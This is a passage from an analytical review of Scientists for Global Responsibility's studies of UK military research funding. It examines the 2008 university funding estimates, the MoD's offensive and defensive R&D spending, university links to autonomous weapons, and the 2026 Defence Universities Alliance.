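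No vice-chancellor agreed to take part. Five refused, two offices suggested a colleague who would speak in a personal capacity, and the rest never replied. Langley and colleagues quote the universities' mission statements about openness and conclude that they are "simply marketing devices". The jibe is fair, but silence was a poor guide to how much military money a university received. The vice-chancellors of Plymouth and Bournemouth, whose universities had hardly any, did not answer either. Cambridge, which had the largest military total, was also the most open, as it published all its funding sources in its official journal.

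The companies were no more forthcoming. BAE Systems ignored eleven requests and QinetiQ ignored several. Rolls-Royce took three months to send short answers. It said that all parties to a project review publications to remove commercially sensitive information. Senior people at two Defence Technology Centres said that staff there screened papers for military sensitivity. These statements are the study's most direct evidence that military and corporate partners affect openness, though nobody could say how often a paper was changed or withheld.

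SGR also approached 78 individuals. About 40 per cent of the researchers without military funding responded, compared with 20 per cent of those with it, so there were probably between 20 and 30 replies in all. Many of those without military funding worried that business and military money made research more conformist. But most respondents in both groups felt that commercial funders let them get on with their work. Langley and colleagues conclude that the worried researchers are "more accurate", mainly because Langley's team had met secrecy elsewhere in the study. That conclusion seems premature, since so few people with military funding replied.

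The evidence on research quality is even thinner. One researcher with military funding produced eleven conference presentations and one journal article in three years, while a comparable researcher without it produced three presentations, four articles and a book chapter. The authors call the finding "impressionistic" but include it among their main conclusions.

### The fivefold claim

Thirteen universities supplied usable figures. The table uses the rounded totals from Corbyn (2008), in *Military has £210m research stake claim*, and the grouping in SGR's text. (Corbyn's own table puts the West of England among the universities chosen for their military links, but SGR's text lists it with the random group.)

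| University | How SGR chose it | Military funding, 2005/06 (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Known links | 4.79 |
| Imperial College London | Known links | 4.43 |
| Bristol | Known links | 3.46 |
| Oxford | Known links | 3.02 |
| Southampton | Known links | 2.65 |
| Edinburgh | Known links | 2.01 |
| University College London | Known links | 0.47 |
| Newcastle | Random | 1.05 |
| West of England | Random | 1.03 |
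| Plymouth | Random | 0.21 |
| Exeter | Random | 0.16 |
| Birkbeck | Random | 0.12 |
| Bournemouth | Random | 0.04 |

These add up to £23.4 million, or £1.8 million each. Langley and colleagues then include about £30 million that the US Department of Defense gave to British university groups in 2004, and arrive at an average of £2.1 million. They do not show this step, but £30 million shared among 100 universities is £0.3 million each, which matches the increase. In official statistics, military funding for the whole sector was £44 million in 2004, or just under £0.4 million per institution. Dividing £2.1 million by £0.4 million gives about five, which is the basis for the claim that the true figure may be five times the official one.

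Seven of the thirteen universities were in the sample because they were known to have military money. Langley and colleagues admit that the sample is skewed, and call the discrepancy "nevertheless very disturbing". But those seven averaged £3 million, while the six chosen at random averaged £0.43 million, close to the official average.

*Study War No More*, a 2007 study by Tim Street and Martha Beale that SGR used as a check, allows a better estimate. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Universities accepting millions of pounds from arms companies, study shows* reports that the study found over 1,900 military projects at 26 universities between 2001 and 2006. SGR calculates that these universities received a little over £58 million a year in military income, excluding one exceptional contract at Cranfield. If the other 85 or so institutions received £0.43 million each, like the six SGR chose at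 random, the national total would be about £95 million, or £125 million with American money included. The official figure might therefore be too low by a factor of two or three, though six universities are far too small a sample to be confident of this.

Some of the remaining gap could come from definitions. SGR counts all the money from its seven companies as military, although Rolls-Royce told it that splitting civil from military research was impractical. More than half of Bristol's government funding came from the trade department, and may have been partly for civil purposes. Bournemouth's money was all for teaching. The period covered is also unclear. The table is headed 2005/06, but its notes give the period as January 2005 to December 2006 unless otherwise stated. If the seven universities without a separate note reported two years of funding, the average before the American money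 falls from £1.8 million to about £1.5 million.

Other choices lower the estimate. The figure for University College London leaves out Dstl, and SGR excluded research council grants throughout. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council was putting £85 million into current projects with QinetiQ, £79 million into projects with BAE Systems and £59 million into projects with Rolls-Royce, with some overlap. These sums cover the whole life of each grant, and some of the work was civil. Even so, classifying them as military or civil could change the total more than anything the universities disclosed.

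SGR's claim that nearly all universities receive some military money is better supported. Across four reports, 42 of 43 universities did, and the records of the other, Leeds Metropolitan, were unclear. But the London School of Economics later reported no military funding, according to SGR's *Military-university collaborations*. The amounts can also be very small. SGR's *Military-university collaborations in the UK* cites a 2012 study in which Imperial College London received £15.2 million over three years and Durham £67,000.

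### Reception in 2007 and 2008

The 2007 briefing got a little sympathetic coverage in the trade press. In *A call to arms*, published in *The Engineer*, Excell compared the $85 billion for military research with the $1 billion for renewable energy and thought it was time for a rethink "if the balance really is this skewed". Lab News' *Military 'too influential' say scientists* (2007) quoted SGR's director, Stuart Parkinson, who linked the briefing to a recent speech on science and development by the prime minister, Gordon Brown.

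*Behind Closed Doors* attracted more attention, partly because of the fivefold claim. Scientists for Global Responsibility's press release gave the claim without mentioning that the sample was skewed. It also quoted Langley as saying many university officials had concerns about military funding but "were afraid to speak out", whereas the report attributes most of these concerns to researchers without military funding.

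*The Guardian* covered the study on 12 June 2008 under the headline "Military influence on research agenda growing, claims report", and *Nature* followed on 18 June with "UK universities in bed with the military", according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's media list. The blog post *Science, Universities and Money* (2008) summarises the *Nature* article, which seems to have focused on the doubts about government statistics. The post also quotes Langley's view that universities should do less to improve weapons and more to benefit society.

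Corbyn reported in *Times Higher Education* SGR's claim that the national total could be as high as £210 million, and included the warning about the sample. Universities UK, which represents the universities, told *Times Higher Education* that it rejected the charge that they were unaccountable, and called the complaints about information requests "unfounded". It added that there were sometimes legitimate commercial or security reasons for withholding details.

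The MoD said it had confidence in the official statistics. As in 2003, it did not collect details of subcontracts centrally, and it said such details would be of no practical use. Most of its money for universities went through other bodies, so the official figure could be complete only if the statisticians had counted the subcontracts some other way, and the MoD did not say whether they had.

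## Later work, 2009 to 2026: spending, autonomous weapons and the Defence Universities Alliance

After 2008 SGR turned from the universities to the MoD's own budget, though Langley and Parkinson first wrote *Science and the Corporate Agenda* (2009), a wider report on commercial influence with chapters on the arms and fossil fuel industries. *Offensive Insecurity* (September 2013), by Parkinson, Barnaby Pace and Philip Webber, examined what kinds of weapon the MoD's research and development money paid for, which the earlier reports could hardly address. It used freedom of information requests to get figures for the MoD's spending on each programme for the three years from April 2008.

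### Offensive and defensive projects

The MoD spent £5.4 billion on research and development in those three years. SGR classed 76 per cent of it as offensive, 12 per cent as defensive and 12 per cent as general (Parkinson 2017, *The Militarisation of Science and Technology in the UK*). SGR counted equipment as offensive if it had a major role in "force projection", meaning the use of force at long range, and relied on military and academic literature to decide. The four largest areas of spending were all in the offensive group.

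| Area | Main projects | Spending, 2008–11 (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons systems | Warheads, new submarines and their reactors | 980 |
| Strike planes | Typhoon, F-35, Tornado | 771 |
| Attack helicopters | Mainly Wildcat | 599 |
| Drones | Mantis, Taranis | 195 |

The sorting is open to dispute because most military equipment can be used for both attack and defence. Typhoons bomb targets abroad, but they also guard British airspace, and the Army uses the Wildcat largely for reconnaissance. The government calls its nuclear weapons a deterrent, which it would presumably class as defensive. Defensive equipment can also support an attack, since body armour protects soldiers invading a country as well as those defending one.

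If a critic moved nuclear weapons out of the offensive category, the offensive share would fall from 76 per cent to about 58 per cent, still a clear majority. Moving the strike planes as well would reduce it to about 44 per cent, and the finding that most of the money went on offensive weapons would no longer hold.

Parkinson notes that about a quarter of the spending was not clearly documented at programme level. The offensive and defensive shares add up to 88 per cent, so either SGR classified some projects on very little information or the percentages apply only to the documented part. If they apply only to the documented part, SGR had shown that about 57 per cent of the total was offensive, and the undocumented quarter could have been offensive, defensive or neither.

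SGR compared this spending with research on "sustainable security", its term for work on the causes of conflict. The category includes poverty, climate change, food and international relations, but also biodiversity and sustainable consumption, which many people would not think of as security research. This broad definition works against SGR's argument, because a narrower one would widen the gap with military spending.

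### The cost of nuclear weapons research

The figure for nuclear weapons comes from an addendum of February 2014. Parkinson (2014), in *Offensive Insecurity*, estimated that Britain spent an average of £327 million a year on nuclear weapons R&D. Of this, £106 million went on warheads, £127 million on a new class of submarine and £94 million on the submarines' reactors. Public spending on renewable energy R&D was £60 million a year over the same period.

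The warhead figure is fairly reliable, but the submarine figures required some judgement because the MoD's headings covered both the submarines that carry nuclear missiles and those that carry only conventional weapons. Parkinson counted all of the "Future Submarines" and "Nuclear propulsion" programmes as spending on nuclear weapons, along with half of three small programmes, and excluded work on the conventionally armed Astute class.

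The reasoning is good. Most of the development work on the Astute class was probably over, because the first boat had been launched in 2007. The early design phase for the new nuclear-armed submarines cost about £900 million between mid-2007 and May 2011, or £225 million a year, and the two large programmes averaged £218 million. The similar figures don't prove that all the money went to the same project. If half the spending on the two programmes had been for other submarines, the total would drop to about £217 million a year. Nuclear weapons would then rank below strike planes, at £257 million, but would still get more than three times as much as renewable energy. Counting all or none of the small programmes changes the total by less than £3 million a year.

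### Other publications and an old estimate

Two later publications extended earlier themes. Langley and Parkinson contributed a chapter, "The political economy of military science", to a Routledge handbook in May 2017. In October 2019 SGR published *Irresponsible Science?*, which it describes as a study of how arms and fossil fuel companies finance professional engineering and science bodies.

SGR was less careful with its older university figures. In the 2017 talk, Parkinson put military funding of universities at about £200 million a year, rightly adding "but figures very uncertain". This was close to SGR's 2008 estimate of £210 million, and had not improved on it in nine years. The talk described the sample behind the 2008 estimate as random, which it mostly was not. One slide attributed the whole £200 million to the arms industry, while another gave it as the total from all military sources.

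### The MoD's share in 2024

The MoD spent £3.1 billion of the government's £20.4 billion research and development total in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026). The MoD's share was 15 per cent, down from 30 per cent in 2003/04.

The share fell mainly because civil spending grew. The MoD's R&D spending rose in cash from £2.6 billion to £3.1 billion, but prices rose by more than half, so it fell in real terms. Government spending on all other R&D rose from about £6 billion to about £17 billion. The balance shifted towards civil research, as SGR had wanted, but not through the transfer from military budgets that Langley had proposed.

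More recently the trend has reversed. In *Government R&D expenditure grows as the balance shifts*, the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for research, puts the MoD's share at 8.3 per cent in 2019 and 16 per cent in 2024. (The 2024 figure is slightly higher than 15 per cent because it leaves out contributions to European Union programmes.) The MoD's spending rose by 16 per cent in 2024, faster than the government total.

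The long comparison is only approximate. Parkinson gave the MoD's share as about one-sixth in 2014 and 2015, so it would have had to halve by 2019 and then double again by 2024. Spending may have moved that much, but a change in what the MoD counted as R&D could produce the same pattern. The ONS also revises its totals, and raised its figure for government R&D spending in 2023 from £17.4 billion to £18.3 billion. Its separate series on R&D carried out in the UK, *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK*, cannot be used for the long comparison because the current release starts in 2022, after an overhaul of the business and university figures.

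Most of the MoD's R&D money goes to private industry, according to a parliamentary briefing summarised in Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*. This has changed little since Langley's first report. R&D takes about 5 per cent of the MoD's budget.

### "No intention of developing them"

SGR's interest in robotic weapons began with the 2007 briefing and grew as artificial intelligence (AI) improved. In a briefing for its 2018 conference, SGR recommended spending at least 20 per cent of AI research and development money on understanding and preventing misuse, according to its *SGR conference 2018 review* (2019). Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, spoke at the conference and then wrote for SGR's journal, *Responsible Science*.

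Burt (2019), in *Lethal and autonomous*, disputes the MoD's 2017 statement that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons "and has no intention of developing them". The dispute is partly about definitions. The MoD counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so a drone that finds and attacks targets with no human involved might not count. A House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The MoD could therefore be telling the truth by its own definition while funding technology that most people would call autonomous weapons.

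Burt's best evidence is the Autonomous Systems Underpinning Research programme, which Dstl funded and BAE Systems managed, with companies and universities taking part. It produced a system for passing targets from high-level drones to lower-level ones, and software for planning drone swarm missions. Target handover has an obvious use in weapons, but the programme also produced a drone that lands on a perch like a bird, which has no obvious particular use.

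The evidence on individual universities is much thinner. Burt lists six with research funded by the MoD, military contractors or both, and describes each area in a few words:

- Cranfield and Loughborough worked on autonomous systems.
- Liverpool worked on drones launched from ships.
- Imperial College London worked on sensors and data analytics.
- University College London worked on imaging and sensors.
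- Cambridge worked on "control and performance".

This shows that the funder was military, but a ship-launched drone may carry only a camera rather than weapons. The sensor work and Cambridge's project are linked to autonomous weapons only because the technology could have both civilian and military uses.

Two of Burt's other points make universities look less important. Burt says that civil companies, such as carmakers and internet firms, influence military AI more than military-funded research does. Burt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, who said that building a small armed autonomous drone is "really not a basic research problem". If that is right, a university that turned down military money might avoid contributing to the weapons without delaying them much.

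### Oxford and Project Tempest

*Are UK universities being drawn into developing autonomous weapons?* (Manthorpe Rizatepe, 2021), written by an Oxford law student and Amnesty UK campaigner, gives more detail about Oxford. A freedom of information request showed that the university's engineering department had received £129,000 from Rolls-Royce for Project Tempest, a programme to develop a new combat aircraft. Tempest is meant to have "scalable autonomy", so it could presumably fly with or without a crew.

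The money is directly linked to a weapon, because nobody is developing Tempest for civilian use. Its link to autonomy is weaker, since Rolls-Royce works mainly on the project's engines and the money may well have paid for engine research.

Other universities had more general connections. Durham was part of the industry team for a Dstl project that flew a swarm of 20 drones, and Imperial hosted a hub for the Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds new military technology. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had a project on coordinating swarms of robots.

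Manthorpe Rizatepe also reports that Oxford received well over £100 million in ten years from Dstl and companies with a large arms business. The article argues that these figures show the military relies heavily on universities, even if only a tiny proportion of the money went on autonomy. The figures may show this for research in general, but if the proportion was tiny, they are weak evidence that the military relies on universities for autonomous weapons. Some of the companies, such as Rolls-Royce and Airbus, also have large civil businesses.

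The proposed remedies are more modest than SGR's in 2005. They include "civil clauses", under which about 20 German universities have promised to do only civilian research, and contracts that forbid funders to use the results in autonomous weapons. Such contracts would suit dual-use research well because they restrict the funder's use of the results without restricting the research itself, but they would be difficult to enforce once the results had been published.

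In reply to a letter from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, the MoD argued that autonomous systems could help armed forces comply with the laws of war, and that a binding treaty would be "counterproductive".

### Sixty-five projects at 13 institutions

The same campaign, to which SGR is affiliated, published the largest study of the subject, *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), in September 2022. Student researchers searched the web for relevant research at 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, and also conducted interviews. They found 65 projects whose results might contribute to autonomous weapons and rated 17 of them as higher risk. *UK universities and the further development of killer robots* (Edwards, 2023) summarised the study for SGR's journal. Edwards was SGR's liaison to the campaign and, like Burt,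 had contributed to the study, so the article is not independent support for it.

A higher-risk project was supposed to meet three conditions: its purpose was weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming; it could make weapons more automated; and its funder was an MoD agency or a contractor known for autonomous military technology. Medium risk covered dual-use research in fields like robotics, such as software for self-driving cars.

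The risk ratings seem to have depended heavily on the funder or partner. The Turing Institute and Southampton had a project on robot swarms, with the stated purpose of disaster response. Griffiths and colleagues rated it as higher risk because the technology is relevant to weapons and one partner was Thales, a French arms company that has developed swarming systems. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not evidence that the project's purpose was military.

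Some of the other links are firmer, because the sponsors are military and have an interest in the results, even if the research stops well short of a weapon. A Cambridge laboratory was developing autonomous robots with the US Army's research organisations. The MoD's accelerator had funded two Southampton projects on people working with drones and with machines that analyse intelligence, though the MoD and the university published only the titles and the funding. Manchester's electrical engineering department had received £106,681 from the missile maker MBDA for unspecified work.

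Andrés Sánchez (2022), in *Is the University of Edinburgh involved in research for autonomous weapons?*, also discusses the University Defence Research Collaboration, which joins Edinburgh with three other universities. The MoD and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council jointly fund it to improve military capabilities, but a better sensor could serve a human operator as well as an autonomous weapon.

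Alba Andrés Sánchez, the campaign's student coordinator, answers the objection that no single project amounts to a weapon by saying that arms companies commission the parts separately (Larkham, 2023, *Students at UK Universities Are Helping Develop Killer Robots*). In her account, one university works on signal processing, another works on coordinating drones, and the company combines the results. This is plausible, because companies divide up most complicated engineering this way. Confirming it would require tracing a result from a laboratory into a product, which neither the study's ratings nor the interview does.

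The claims became stronger as others repeated them. Griffiths and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim all the projects currently contribute directly to autonomous weapons. In Larkham's article, the 17 higher-risk projects, 26 per cent of the total, were "directly contributing to AI weaponry". The campaign also chose the 13 institutions for their technical expertise and military links, so it unsurprisingly found relevant work at every one.

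The study quotes a figure of nearly £40 million for the grants that arms companies gave to 15 universities with highly ranked engineering departments between 2015 and 2018. That is less than £1 million a year each, at universities where one would expect military funding to be above average. The figure excludes money from the MoD, but it bears on SGR's old estimate because it makes £200 million a year from industry alone look too high.

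### Replies from universities and researchers

Several universities denied involvement. Southampton said it had "consistently, and without exception, refused" to design or develop weapons. Manchester and Strathclyde said their work did not involve the direct or indirect manufacture of autonomous weapons or components. Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms" and pointed to humanitarian uses for its swarm robotics.

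These denials are mostly compatible with the study's findings. A university can truthfully say that it does not build weapons while doing research that a weapons company finds useful. Griffiths and colleagues accept that none of the research at these four universities was primarily intended for autonomous weapons, but they criticise the universities for having no policy to stop partners from using it that way. Edinburgh came closest to agreeing. Its science and engineering college described most of its research as "application agnostic" or benign but accepted that others could misuse it, and the university said it intended to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons.

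The students had as much trouble getting information as SGR had. They sent more than 15 freedom of information requests and did not get a full answer to any. Imperial would help them phrase a request only if they explained why they were asking. When the campaign wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions in October 2022, few replied, according to Edwards.

The interviews offer a little evidence about influence on individual scientists. A Cambridge roboticist did not actively support autonomous weapons but would consider working with organisations connected to them if that kept the research funded. Edwards writes that researchers are "often" made to choose between their ethics and their projects, but an example like this is weak support for such a broad claim. A students' union officer at Nottingham told Larkham that doctoral students feared losing their funding if the university cut its military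 ties. University managers had apparently told the officer to work out how else to pay for the engineering department. These accounts fit SGR's 2007 argument that departments short of money cannot easily refuse military funding, but they come from very few people.

### Current plans for military AI

The government has since made autonomy a much larger part of its military plans. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 recommended more drones and autonomous systems, and £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect weapons systems. The aim is to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal". An academic quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* accepts that the plans may achieve this but warns that they endanger the forces' legal and ethical standards.

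By 2022 the government had added to its older statement about fully autonomous weapons, promising Parliament that there would always be "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of autonomous systems, from development to deployment. This promise does not rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets, provided that people were sufficiently involved in designing it and deciding where to send it.

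SGR is planning a report on a different aspect, the environmental costs of military AI, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *SGR Appeal 2026/27*.

### The Defence Universities Alliance

On 13 July 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard launched the Defence Universities Alliance at the University of Manchester, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK 'defence alliance' to boost research* (2026). The MoD chose 35 founding members from almost 100 applicants. The alliance connects them with the MoD, the armed forces and the government's scientific advisers on national security, and focuses on fields such as AI, robotics, cyber security and aerospace engineering.

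*35 universities join UK defence alliance* (Langford, 2026) reports that the MoD wants more graduates to go into defence jobs and that the alliance is part of a £182 million skills package. The MoD also expects research that improves battlefield equipment and medical care for soldiers and veterans. Pollard said that working with universities "boosts skills and helps keep our country safe".

In Times Higher Education's *Defence work a 'fundamental responsibility' of universities*, Anthony Finkelstein, president of City St George's, University of London, and a former government adviser on national security, calls contributing to defence a "fundamental responsibility" of scientists and educators. Finkelstein argues that democracies are under attack and need defending. A reader who accepts this argument will see military research as a duty, and may not be troubled by SGR's evidence that there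 is a lot of it.

The campaign group Demilitarise Education wants universities to stay out of the alliance. Its *Defence Universities Alliance*, published in October 2026 with a coalition of other groups, argues that the alliance will draw research away from social and environmental problems, steer students into the arms trade and lend universities' prestige to the military. It quotes the MoD as saying that the alliance will "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security" and "promote Defence within the national student body".

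Those quotations are the strongest part of the objection because in them the MoD says it aims to change what universities do. SGR had to infer that the military wanted this from committee seats and grants. It is unclear whether the MoD will succeed. The members' charter promises to respect academic freedom, and many universities evidently wanted closer ties already, since nearly two-thirds of the applicants were turned away.

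Other parts of the objection are weaker. Demilitarise Education says that the charter makes members promote the armed forces, but the words it quotes require them to "publish and raise awareness" of the alliance itself. It also claims that £1 million of defence spending creates only 2.4 jobs, compared with nearly 10 from capital investment in sectors like education and energy. Pollard says that MoD spending supports more than 272,000 jobs in industry. The Ministry of Defence's *Departmental Resources* puts defence spending in 2024/25 at £60.2 billion, which would mean about 4.5 jobs per £1 million, so the two sides must be counting differently. Even 4.5 is less than half the campaigners' figure for education and energy. That is awkward for a minister who presents defence as "an engine for growth", but it does not affect the argument from security.
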